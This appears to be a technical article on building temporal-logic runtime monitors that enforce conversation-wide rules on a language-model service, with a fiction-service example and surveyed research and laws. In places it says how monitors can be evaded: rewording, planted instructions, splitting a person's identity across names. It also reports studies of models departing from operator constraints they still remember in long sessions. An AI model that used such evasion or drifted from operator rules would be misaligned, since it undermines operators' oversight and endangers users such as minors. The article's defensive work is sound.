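# Runtime monitoring of rules that depend on the whole conversation with a language model

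## Why checking each message separately misses some violations

Runtime monitoring means checking a program against stated rules while it runs. The field took the name "runtime verification" from a 2001 workshop, and early work at NASA's Ames Research Center applied it to software for spacecraft, rovers and aircraft. Researchers now apply it to large language models. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) treats the model as an opaque component whose internal reasoning can't be verified, but whose output a separate program can supervise.

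Many safety filters for chatbots check only one message, or one message and its reply. This is enough to catch a request for bomb-making instructions, which is objectionable anywhere in a conversation, but not a violation that depends on something the user said much earlier.

### A service with four rules

Take an interactive-fiction service. The user plays a character, and a language model narrates and plays everyone else. The operator has set four rules:

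- **R1.** A scene may continue only if the user opted in and has not said stop since.
- **R2.** No romantic content once the user has disclosed being a minor.
- **R3.** The model may reveal at most three of six identifying details about a real person in total. Suppose the six are full name, employer, home town, age, school and car.
- **R4.** The service reminds the user at least every three hours that this is an AI.

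A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply, and a *session* is all the turns of one conversation, in order. Each of the four rules is a *stateful invariant*, meaning it must hold at every turn and depends on facts accumulated from earlier turns.

Two short sessions under R1 start the same way. At turn 1, the user opts in and the model opens a scene in an old hotel. At turn 2, the first user's character climbs the stairs, while the second user writes that they want to stop playing and the model acknowledges it. At turn 3, both users type "What time is it?" and the model gives both the same reply, "The clock on the landing strikes eleven. Below you, someone is trying the door."

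In the first session, that reply continues the story. In the second, the user has left the story and probably wants to know the time, but the reply continues the scene anyway, which R1 forbids. The two turns are identical, so a filter that checks only the current turn must give the same result for both. It will either miss the violation or block a permitted reply, and neither better training nor a different threshold would change that.

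### Traces and monitors

The difference between the two sessions becomes visible once each turn has a short description in fixed terms. A *proposition* is a yes-or-no fact about a turn, such as "the user said stop" or "the reply continues the scene". A *labeller* (text patterns, a classifier or another language model) decides which propositions hold at each turn. The resulting sequence of sets is the *trace*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, a monitor for attempts to talk a model out of its safety training over several turns, write the trace as A₀A₁…A_T, where A_t is the set of propositions that hold at turn t. The two hotel sessions give these traces:

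| Turn | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {opt-in, scene} | {opt-in, scene} |
| 2 | {scene} | {stop} |
| 3 | {scene} | {scene} |

A *monitor* is a program that reads the trace turn by turn and reports whether a rule is violated, satisfied or undecided. To check R1, it needs one bit of memory, which an opt-in sets and a stop clears. At turn 3 the bit is on in the first session and off in the second, which is enough to decide whether each session violates R1. R2 also needs one bit. R3 needs the set of details already revealed (a count would not work, because giving the same home town twice reveals nothing new), and R4 needs the time of the last reminder. All of this takes far less memory than the transcript. Labeling the turns is harder, because a line such as "I'm only fifteen" may be a disclosure or a piece of fictional dialogue.

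Li and colleagues add a condition that any live monitor has to meet. The labels for a user's message or a reply may depend only on the conversation up to and including it. Two sessions with the same opening therefore have the same opening trace, and nothing that happens later can change a label.

A monitor of this kind can detect violations or prevent them. SpecGuard does both with the same compiled rules. In audit mode, it goes through a finished conversation and records where it first broke a rule. In runtime mode, it holds the model's candidate reply in a private buffer, advances the monitor as though the turn were complete, and releases the reply only if no forbidden pattern has matched.

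If the system detects a violation of R3 only after the fact, the fourth detail has already been revealed. To prevent the violation, the system has to hold the reply back, and meanwhile the user cannot watch it appear word by word. Prevention also works only on the service's messages, because nobody can hold back what the user types. Withholding a reply does not help with R4, because the service has to add the reminder.

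### The gap in formal terms

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a definition of the failures that turn-by-turn filters miss, which they call Conversational Risk Accumulation. Let S = (t₁, …, tₙ) be a session. Let y(S) be 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy and 0 otherwise. Let g(tᵢ) be any risk score between 0 and 1 that depends on turn tᵢ alone. The session shows the failure if three conditions hold together:

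1. y(S) = 1, so the session is a violation.
2. maxᵢ g(tᵢ) < τ, so every single turn scores below the turn threshold τ.
3. There is a scoring function G that also takes the earlier turns into account, with maxᵢ G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ, so the history reveals the violation at the session threshold θ.

Checking each message separately can miss violations of R3. Suppose the model mentions a person's home town at turn 2, their employer at turn 6, their age at turn 9 and their car at turn 15. Each answer looks harmless on its own, so a filter that scores each at 0.2 against a threshold τ of 0.5 lets all four through, even though the fourth breaks the rule. Mishra and colleagues call this pattern aggregation leakage, and trace it to an old observation in privacy research that harmless disclosures can become sensitive in combination. An operator could catch this session by lowering τ to 0.15, but the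 filter would then also flag every session in which the model reveals only one such detail, which R3 allows.

The third condition is weaker than it looks, because a function G that returns 1 for every turn of every conversation satisfies it. The definition is useful in practice only when someone fixes G in advance and also requires that it not flag harmless sessions, as Mishra and colleagues do when they test their own detector.

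The argument applies only to filters that see one turn. Some guard models take the whole conversation as input, so they have the information needed to detect these violations. Li and colleagues object to these models because the criterion for a violation is in the model's weights or in a judging prompt, where nobody can inspect it or check it separately.

### What a finite conversation can prove

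A monitor has access only to the conversation so far, which limits the kinds of rule it can check. Computer scientists divide such rules into safety properties, which informally state that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. "Safety" is a technical term here, unrelated to harm.

*Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) defines safety properties formally. Let a property L be the set of infinite traces it allows. L is a safety property if every trace σ outside L has some finite opening part σ[1..k] such that, for every continuation ρ, the combined trace σ[1..k]·ρ is also outside L. This opening part is called a *bad prefix*, and nothing that follows it can undo the violation.

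The three turns of the second hotel session are a bad prefix for R1. The model may apologise at turn 4, and the user may opt in again, but the scene still continued without consent at turn 3. Likewise, later turns cannot undo a violation of R2 (romantic content after the disclosure) or R3 (a fourth detail).

No finite prefix can prove that a liveness property has been violated. Suppose R4 required only that the service remind the user again at some point. After ten hours without a reminder, the rule would still be unbroken, because the reminder might still come. The three-hour limit makes R4 a safety property. Once three hours pass without a reminder, the bad prefix is complete, and a late reminder does not undo the violation. A rule that says "eventually" should therefore have a deadline if a live monitor is meant to enforce it.

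A monitor can also settle an open-ended obligation by waiting for the session to end. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) monitor the actions that a language model takes through software tools, such as issuing a refund. For a rule of the form "every trigger eventually gets a response", their monitor reports the contract as active while a response is outstanding, and as failed if the session closes without one. This suits a refund workflow with a clear finish. A chat window that the user may reopen later has no obvious end, so the operator would have to declare one.

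Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor can enforce a safety property if it can halt the system at the first violating action, and Xiao and colleagues build on this result. This method does not work for a pure liveness property, because a breach of one has no first violating action.

### Why the system prompt is not enough

An operator could instead write R1 to R4 into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. This takes almost no effort and is worth doing, but the system prompt only influences the reply, and no separate step checks the reply against it. The evidence on how reliably this works in long conversations is mixed, though reliability has clearly improved since 2025.

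In *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, which is similar to the rules above, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

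The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's later figure of over 95 percent reliability for an updated GPT-5 in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. It also describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry safety-relevant context from one conversation to the next. These notes keep explicit state outside the conversation, but they inform the model's judgement rather than enforce a fixed rule.

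The best-known academic result concerns a related problem. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, May 2025) took tasks that models could solve from a single full instruction and had a simulated user reveal the same information one piece per turn. Across 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by 39% on average. The best runs got only a little worse. Most of the loss came from a wider gap between good and bad runs of the same task, because models guessed early and then kept relying on the guess. In February 2026, The Decoder reported in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* that the drop shrank to 33% when the team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward.

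The drop also does not look inevitable. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to a mismatch between what users intend and what models infer, and they used that explanation to reduce it considerably. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (May 2026) trained small models to recover 92–100% of their single-turn performance. In *MIRAGE* (September 2026), a test of how assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 kept 94% of its correct answers in the 80k-depth condition, while open models lost far more.

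These studies all measure whether a model solves a task, which is only indirect evidence of whether it follows a rule. Two studies from spring 2026 provide more direct evidence.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models followed constraints collected from real chats, such as "All responses must be snarky", over 50-turn conversations. With one constraint, set at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three constraints at once, and by 63% when constraints were added one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in the easier settings and 40% in the hardest. When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its initial level, then declined faster than before. These are rules of style, and ten of the 11 models were open-weight, so the figures do not transfer directly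 to R2 on a leading commercial model. The decline still suggests that a model may follow an operator's instructions less reliably late in a long session if they appear only at the start.

Models can depart from constraints without forgetting them. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, April 2026) describes a test of seven models. Each model received a research brief with hard constraints and a system prompt telling it to track them. A simulated user then pressed for changes such as "Make it more novel" over six turns. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the constraints in a side conversation, and accuracy on the last of these checks was 97.3%. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of runs in which a model restated the constraints correctly but still departed from them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

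The measured rate depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the same range was 42.1% to 98.7%, and Opus rated most of the departures as stretching a constraint, not breaking it. Human raters give a steadier measure, finding an outright violation in 7.7% of single-turn proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure. Asking the models to revisit the brief midway helped only some of them, so repeating the rules in the prompt is not a reliable fix either.

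A second language model could read the transcript and judge whether a rule has been broken, but it has a similar difficulty. In controlled experiments, *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) found that language models judged rules about order and timing less accurately when the relevant events were further apart and when there were more constraints and propositions. When language models only labelled events and a formal monitor handled the reasoning over time, even small labelling models matched or beat frontier models judging alone. For R1, this means a language model labels whether "I think I'm done here" counts as a stop, and an ordinary program records the result. This works only if someone has first written R1 in a form the program can execute.

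## Writing a conversation rule in temporal logic

Ordinary logic can describe a single turn by combining propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). For example, "scene → opt-in" is false at a turn only when the reply continues the scene and the user does not opt in at that turn. That formula is too strict for R1, since most users opt in once and then play for many turns. Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other turns.

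### Operators for the past and the future

The standard version, linear temporal logic (LTL), dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli and treats a conversation as one line of turns. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, define its main operators as follows, where i is the current turn:

| Operator | True at turn i when |
|---|---|
| previous p | there is a turn i−1, and p holds there |
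| once p | p holds at turn i or at some earlier turn |
| historically p | p holds at turn i and at every earlier turn |
| p since q | q holds at some turn j ≤ i, and p holds at every turn after j up to and including i |
| next p | there is a turn i+1, and p holds there |
| eventually p | p holds at turn i or at some later turn |
| always p | p holds at turn i and at every later turn |
| p until q | q holds at some turn j ≥ i, and p holds at every turn from i up to but not including j |

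Past-time temporal logic uses only the first four. The first two rules of the interactive-fiction service need one or two operators each:

- R1: always (scene → (¬stop since opt-in))
- R2: always (romantic → ¬once minor)

In the second hotel session, where the user stops at turn 2 and the story continues anyway, R1 works out like this:

| Turn | Propositions | ¬stop since opt-in | scene → (¬stop since opt-in) |
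|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {opt-in, scene} | true | true |
| 2 | {stop} | false | true |
| 3 | {scene} | false | false |

Turn 2 is fine because the reply does not continue the scene. Turn 3 breaks the rule.

Small choices in these definitions affect what a rule permits. "Once" includes the current turn, so R2 forbids a romantic reply to the message in which the user discloses being a minor. "Since" requires its left side to hold only after the turn where its right side held. If a user writes "I'm in. No, wait, stop", both propositions hold at the same turn, and R1 as written counts that user as having consented. R1 can be corrected to count an opt-in only when the same turn contains no stop: always (scene → (¬stop since (opt-in ∧ ¬stop))). The stricter formula also wrongly blocks the scene when the user writes "Stop. Actually, fine, I'm in", but the user can then opt in with one more message.

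### Verdicts on an unfinished conversation

The original definition of LTL assumes an infinite trace, but a monitor at turn 3 has only three turns to check. One solution is LTLf, a version of the logic for finite traces, which treats the last turn as the end. Under LTLf, "eventually p" is false if p has not held by the last turn. This suits an audit of a closed session, but in a live session the monitor would report a failure at turn 1 even though p may still hold at turn 2.

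*Monitoring of real-time properties*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, instead proposes three verdicts in a version of the logic called LTL3. A rule is true if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. These correspond to a monitor's satisfied, violated and undecided. Suppose the service adds the rule "¬romantic until age-check", which forbids romantic content until the user passes an age check. The verdict is undecided at first. If the user passes the check before any romantic content appears, the verdict becomes permanently satisfied, and the monitor can stop tracking the rule. If romantic content comes first, the verdict becomes permanently violated.

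R1 to R4 all begin with "always", so in an open session they can be undecided or violated but never satisfied, because the next turn might violate them. Bauer and colleagues consider it misleading to call such a rule true just because it hasn't been violated yet. Some rules can never be decided from a finite trace, such as Brunello and colleagues' example "infinitely many times p", so a live monitor for them would be useless.

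### Why past operators are enough

People often state rules in terms of the future. R2 could read "if the user discloses being a minor, there is no romantic content from then on", which becomes always (minor → always ¬romantic). This formula and the earlier one allow exactly the same conversations. Every safety property that LTL can express has an equivalent formula of the form "always φ" in which φ contains only past operators. Brunello and colleagues credit this result to Chang, Manna and Pnueli (1992) and note that it also holds on finite traces.

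The past form suits monitoring because the conversation so far determines whether φ is true at the current turn. The monitor evaluates φ at each turn and reports a violation the first time φ is false, without analyzing possible continuations.

Past formulas can also lead to much smaller monitors. A common method is to compile the formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the length of a past formula, but doubly exponentially for LTLf in general. For scale, 2¹⁰ is 1,024, whereas 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰ has 309 digits. Brunello and colleagues show that a program can evaluate "always φ" on a finite trace without an automaton, in time proportional to the length of the trace times the length of the formula.

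Two equivalent formulas can differ in when a monitor detects a violation. Over an endless conversation, "always ¬romantic" and "always ¬previous romantic" forbid the same thing, but a monitor that evaluates the second directly detects a romantic reply one turn late. A rule meant to withhold a reply should therefore refer to the current turn wherever it can.

### Counting disclosures

R3 limits the model to three of six identifying details about a real person. Let d₁ to d₆ stand for "the reply reveals the full name", "the reply reveals the employer" and so on. The formula is:

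- R3: always (at most three of once d₁, once d₂, …, once d₆ are true)

"At most three" is shorthand for a conjunction of 15 formulas, each ruling out one choice of four details from the six. The first is ¬(once d₁ ∧ once d₂ ∧ once d₃ ∧ once d₄). The monitor needs six bits, one for each "once dᵢ". Each bit is a *latch*, meaning that it stays set after an event sets it.

The equivalent automaton has one state for each permitted set of details. The permitted sets are the empty set, six sets of one detail, 15 of two and 20 of three, which makes 42 states. Sets of four or more all break the rule, so they share a single violation state, for a total of 43. No two of these states can merge. For example, revealing the car after {name, employer, age} breaks the rule, but revealing it after {name, employer, car} does not.

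With 20 details and a limit of ten, there are only 20 bits to store, but the automaton has 616,667 states. For rules of this kind, an operator should store the bits and count how many are set instead of building the automaton.

### Clock time and the three-hour notice

R4 has a three-hour limit, but LTL has no clock, and the next turn may come ten seconds or two hours after the last one. Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so that "once≤3h p" means that p held at some point in the last three hours. Let "start" mark the beginning of the session:

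- R4: always once≤3h (start ∨ reminder)

Bauer and colleagues use a related logic, timed LTL, with one operator for the time since an event last occurred and another for the time until it next occurs. The second is hard to monitor because the rest of the trace is not yet known. A deadline is therefore easier to check when the formula uses the time since the last reminder.

A monitor that runs only when a turn arrives can miss a breach of R4. Suppose a session starts at 18:00, and the user writes at 20:50 and again at 21:10. The deadline passes at 21:00 with no reminder, but the reply at 21:10 includes one. The formula is true at 20:50, because the session started less than three hours earlier, and true again at 21:10, because of the reminder. To detect the breach, the service has to add a timer event to the trace just after 21:00.

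Two American states have laws that set a three-hour interval. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, according to LexBlog. The two laws cover different people and require different notices.

New York's law is closer to R4. Section 1702 of its General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) covers every user of an AI companion. At the beginning of an interaction, and at least every three hours while it continues, the operator must notify the user that they are not communicating with a human. The opening notice "need not exceed once per day". A monitor therefore has to keep a record of the last opening notice across sessions, and someone has to decide whether "day" means a calendar day or 24 hours.

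California's SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires the three-hour notice only for a user whom the operator knows to be a minor. The notice must remind the user to take a break as well as state that the chatbot is artificial. For everyone else, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, with no set interval. The three-hour duty looks like this:

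- California: always (known-minor → once≤3h (start ∨ break-and-AI-notice))

The statute does not say how to time the notices when the operator learns the user's age partway through a session. If the operator learns it four hours into a session without notices, the formula is false at that moment, before the operator has had any chance to comply. Restarting the clock when the operator learns the age would avoid this, but a lawyer should approve that interpretation. Both states also limit the duty to "continuing" interactions, and neither provision sets how long a pause must be to end an interaction.

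SB 243 covers the interactive-fiction service only if the service fits the law's definition of a companion chatbot, which includes being able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The law exempts video game bots only if they keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. An open-ended storytelling model would have trouble meeting those conditions.

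SB 243 also lets an injured user sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An operator may therefore need to know how many notices it missed. A single final verdict of "violated" does not include that count, so the monitor should also log each missed deadline.

California has since changed its rules. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which limits how long minors can use chatbots, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. An August version of the bill, the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, appears to end the amended section before the three-hour clause, and it adds a new chapter with separate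 protections for children. A California formula written now should take its trigger and interval from the signed text of SB 1119, not from SB 243 alone.

### What a fixed list of propositions cannot express

R3 needs only six propositions because it concerns one person. An operator would more likely want the same limit for every real person who comes up, and nobody can list those people in advance. First-order temporal logic handles this by giving propositions arguments. With revealed(x, d) for "the reply reveals detail d about person x", the general rule is:

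- always, for every person x, at most three details d satisfy once revealed(x, d)

The monitor now needs six bits for each person, so its memory grows as the conversation mentions more people. The labeller also has to recognise that "Anna" and "my sister" are the same person. If it treats them as two people, the model can reveal three details about each without the monitor reporting a violation.

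*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a system for models that act through software tools. Agent-C translates temporal rules into first-order logic and checks each action against them while the model is still generating it. The check uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold together. If the action would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and samples another. Checking tool calls is easier than checking conversation because a call to refund an order, for example, already has the order number in a named field.

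Rules about rates cause a different problem. Propositional temporal logic can in principle express "no more than five of the last 50 replies may be romantic", because the monitor has to store only 50 yes-or-no facts, but the formula would be very long. If the window is an hour of clock time, the number of turns in it has no fixed limit, and the monitor needs timestamps. No propositional formula can express "no more than a tenth of all replies in a session may be romantic", because the monitor has to keep counts that can grow without limit, which a finite automaton cannot do.

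Stream languages, such as Lola, are designed for rules like these. The author writes equations that compute a new value at each turn from current and earlier values. For the last rule, one equation counts replies, a second counts romantic replies, and a third raises an alarm when the second count exceeds a tenth of the first. The equations are easy to read and can also express averages and time windows, but they lack some of the automatic analysis available for propositional formulas, such as a general procedure for deciding whether two rules are equivalent.

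For a small service, the simplest language that can express the rule is usually the best choice. R1 and R2 gain nothing from first-order logic, and a one-line formula is much easier for a reviewer to check against the policy than a program is.

### Rules without a sharp meaning

Many policies are vaguer than R1 to R4. For example, "do not encourage dependence" can be written as always ¬encourages-dependence, but the labeller still has to decide what counts as encouragement, and the temporal logic does not help with that decision.

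The alternative is to choose specific patterns that are easier to recognise:

- always (goodbye → ¬pleads-to-stay)
- always ¬discourages-seeing-friends
- always (asks-for-human-help → gives-contact)

An operator can test each of these three rules and explain an alarm to a user. But a model could satisfy all three while flattering someone for six hours a day, which is arguably what the policy was written to prevent. The rules can also flag harmless conversations, such as a story in which a character begs the hero not to leave. Someone who reads only the monitor's verdicts cannot see where the rules are narrower or broader than the policy.

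Professional fact-checkers have a similar problem, because no formal definition of a correct verdict exists. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that four of the five commitments in the profession's code of principles govern the process and not the result. For example, checkers promise to give their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. SB 243 takes a similar approach. The statute requires a reminder to take a break every three hours, which a program can check, and leaves unhealthy attachment undefined.

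Procedural rules like these are useful as long as the operator does not confuse them with the original aim. If the monitor reports no violations of the three formulas above, the operator can conclude only that the labeller found none of the three patterns. The operator should keep the policy's original wording next to the formulas and have people check a sample of sessions against it. Any session they find that breaks the policy but none of the formulas is a candidate for a new formula.

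### Translating rules from English

Most people who write conversation policies don't know temporal logic, but they could take a shortcut and have a language model translate their rules. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, tested this for past-time logic on 30 English sentences adapted from an expert-written set. With only a description of the operators, GPT-3.5 translated 10% of them correctly. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised this to 43%, and GPT-4 with the same prompt got 28 of 30 right. These models are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do, but the kinds of mistake they made are still useful to know.

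One sentence required that a robot always be at q₁ and that, whenever it was at q₃, it not be at q₂. GPT-3.5 applied "historically" to the first clause but not the second, so the second covered only one moment of the run. The formula was well formed and looked plausible. If the same mistake dropped the "always" from R2, leaving "romantic → ¬once minor", an audit that evaluated it only at the final turn would miss a violation in the middle of the session.

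A stricter method limits what the model can write. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent runs any tools. To turn the user's request into temporal formulas, a language model picks from ten typed templates, such as "b is allowed only after a" or "after a, b never occurs", and fills in the names of tools. Ordinary code then rejects any unknown name and compiles the filled-in templates into formulas. The formulas are in a branching-time logic, but the team notes that a linear-time one would have been enough for its examples.

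To test whether the templates were necessary, Nikolaou and colleagues also had four models write formulas directly for 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work. They counted an output as valid if its syntax was correct and every name in it existed.

| Method | Valid outputs | Tasks with no invalid output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, GPT-4.1 nano | 182 of 655 | 12 of 97 |
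| Direct, GPT-4.1 mini | 574 of 612 | 79 of 97 |
| Direct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 551 of 554 | 94 of 97 |
| Direct, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 493 of 494 | 96 of 97 |
| Templates, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 182 of 182 | 97 of 97 |

Most of the weakest model's failures (419 of 473) came from invented names, which a simple lookup can catch. Haiku was the only model tested both with and without templates, and templates removed just one invalid formula. These results give little reason to expect that templates would help a strong model write many more valid formulas. Templates may help a weak model much more, but this wasn't tested. The better argument for templates is that a person can review ten forms once and then trust the code that compiles them.

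Producing valid output is also much easier than capturing what the user meant. On the same 97 tasks, all the template outputs were valid, but they had exactly the right set of required actions in only 85. Giving credit for actions that the user wanted only under some condition raised this to 88. In banking, the score was 12 of 16 by either measure.

Even a formula with the right actions can omit part of the request. In one example, the user asked the agent to check recent transactions and change the password if anything looked suspicious. The system's formula required that a password change remain possible after the check, which is also satisfied by a plan that changes the password whether or not anything looks suspicious.

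Templates restrict the rules as well as the model. R2 fits "after a, b never occurs" exactly, but R1 does not fit "b is allowed only after a", because a stop has to withdraw the permission. The nearest match for R1 is a template that allows an action only while a named condition holds, such as "consent is active". Someone then has to define that condition elsewhere, and the definition contains the "since" that makes R1 difficult.

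The most practical check on a translation is to try it on short traces for which the policy's author already knows the right answer. Here are three candidate conditions for continuing a scene under R1. All three are valid, and each is a believable reading of "only if the user opted in and has not said stop since":

| Trace | ¬stop since opt-in | once opt-in | once opt-in ∧ ¬once stop |
|---|---|---|---|
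| {opt-in, scene}, {scene}, {scene} | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| {opt-in, scene}, {stop}, {scene} | violation | permitted | violation |
| {opt-in, scene}, {stop}, {opt-in, scene} | permitted | permitted | violation |

The second candidate does not account for the stop, and the third never allows the user to come back. Even an author who cannot read the formulas can see that the second trace should be a violation and the third should not.

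A language model can also draft such traces. When Cohen and Peled asked GPT-4 for traces that satisfied or broke each English sentence, 163 of 180 were correct. For the two sentences it had mistranslated, five of the six traces meant to satisfy them were correct, so the traces could have exposed the faulty formulas. The model should write the traces from the English sentence, not the formula, because traces derived from a wrong formula would match it and not reveal the error.

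## Turning messages into facts a monitor can use

A temporal-logic monitor evaluates a rule exactly, but only against the trace it receives. Suppose a user of the interactive-fiction service ends a scene at turn 2 by writing "Let's call it a night", and the labeller does not recognise this as a stop. If the model continues the story at turn 3, the monitor finds no violation of R1 because the trace contains no stop, and rewriting the formula would not help.

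The published guarantees have the same limit. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's verdicts are correct if the labeller never assigns a wrong proposition or leaves out a relevant one. Li and colleagues prove that SpecGuard applies its formulas exactly to a finished trace, but their proof doesn't cover how the trace is produced.

*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a labelling failure. The system uses a language model to estimate how likely each proposition is to be true of a prompt and its reply, then passes the probabilities to written rules. One test prompt asked how to get another person's official record. The model gave a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the reply was. Unsafe compliance requires both, so its probability under the rules was 0.006, and the system let the reply through. The arithmetic was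 right, but no proposition covered whose record it was. The team considers the reply arguably safe anyway, because it only directed the user to the relevant government office.

### Choosing the propositions

Li and colleagues accept a proposition only if it meets four conditions:

1. The labeller can decide it from the conversation so far.
2. It is an observation, not a verdict.
3. It separates at least one pair of similar dialogues that differ in safety.
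4. More than one rule can use it, and it stays linked to the text that supports it.

For R2, "the user says they are under 18" is a better proposition than "the user is a minor" because a conversation does not show anyone's age. A formula that used "inappropriate romance" would only repeat the labeller's judgement, since that label already decides whether R2 was broken. "The user said stop" is useful because it separates the two hotel sessions, which are otherwise the same. When someone disputes an alarm, a reviewer can check the label in seconds if the log contains the supporting text, such as "I turn sixteen in May", and its turn number.

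SpecGuard records separately whether the user has a harmful objective, whether they ask for a way to carry it out, and whether the reply has substance, gives procedural detail or refuses. Its formulas combine these facts to express "the model delivered harmful help", which has no proposition of its own. The labeller still has to use judgement, but each decision is narrower and easier to check.

More propositions do not always help. Chatterji and colleagues compared policies with 4, 8, 16 and 24 propositions on 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts. Going from 4 to 16 reduced harmful answers from 2.0% to 0.5% and needless refusals from 16.4% to 14.4%. Going from 16 to 24 changed neither rate. The improvement from 4 to 16 is a difference of three unsafe prompts and five safe ones, so it is weak evidence that more propositions help. An operator could start with only the propositions that the rules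 mention, and add one when a reviewer finds two conversations that deserve different verdicts but have the same trace.

### How SpecGuard labels a turn

SpecGuard has 15 propositions in three groups:

| About | Propositions |
|---|---|
| The history | the active context concerns a harmful objective; an earlier turn established the objective now referred to |
| The user's message | harmful objective; request for execution; evasion tactic; request to continue; increase in intent; reference to an earlier objective |
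| The reply | substantive content; procedural detail; specific method; help that enables action; harmful content aimed at a particular target; partial assistance; effective refusal |

The labeller contains no learned model. It uses 52 text matchers in nine families, which look for things such as step-by-step lists, quantities with units, requests to continue and refusals. Six more matchers connect pieces of evidence across turns. Labelling then takes four steps:

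1. **Evidence.** The program splits each message into short units and runs the matchers over windows of up to three neighbouring units. Each match produces a record of the speaker, the matcher, the value found and its position in the text. In long user messages, the program skips quoted text and any code that is not attached to a request.
2. **Request frame.** The program combines compatible records into a description of what the user is asking for, including the type of risk and whether the request is affirmed or negated. A request may be direct or may depend on an earlier one. For "continue with that", the program creates a frame only if the history contains an active objective of the same risk type.
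3. **Guard.** Fixed conditions determine which facts the program accepts. To accept that a reply gives detailed assistance, for example, it needs an affirmed request for action, evidence of both the topic and a procedure in the same window, a specific parameter or piece of code, and no effective refusal.
4. **Proposition.** A fixed table maps the accepted facts to the 15 propositions.

The guard is meant to exclude isolated keywords, negated expressions, safety discussions and objectives from earlier in the conversation that are no longer active. A reviewer can trace any proposition back through the frame to the exact words. Li and colleagues report how well the whole system detects attacks, but not how often each of the 15 propositions is right, so an operator who wants to reuse one in another rule would have to measure its accuracy first.

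### Text patterns, classifiers and language models

The main alternatives to text patterns are a small classifier trained for each proposition and a general language model given a written description of the proposition.

| | Text patterns | Small classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per turn | milliseconds on an ordinary processor | usually milliseconds | often seconds, usually on a graphics processor |
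| Paraphrase | misses wording that nobody anticipated | handles wording close to its training examples | handles most wording |
| Languages | those with their own patterns | those in its training data | many, with uneven quality |
| Manipulation | misspelling and rewording | unusual wording | unusual wording and instructions in the text |
| Adding a proposition | write and test patterns | collect and label examples | write a description |

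On an Apple M4 processor, SpecGuard takes an average of 13.8 milliseconds to label and monitor each turn. PL-Guard, with a 14-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia H100, takes about 30 seconds per example. Generating the original reply takes about 12 of those seconds, and much of the rest probably goes into writing a revised reply. PL-Guard took only 6.6 seconds longer with 24 propositions than with four, or about a third of a second per added proposition. That is acceptable for a service with five or six propositions, though the delay would be noticeable if the service held back every reply until the labels were ready.

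Chatterji and colleagues also provide some evidence on paraphrase. They counted needless refusals once with text patterns such as "I'm sorry" and once with a separate language model. When the model being tested had the safety policy in its prompt, the patterns counted 98.8% of its replies to safe prompts as refusals, while the language model counted 33.2%. The language model's labels can be wrong too, but much of the gap is probably because the patterns also count caveats and hedged answers. A pattern for "stop" in a story would similarly wrongly match "Don't stop!" and "We stop at the inn".

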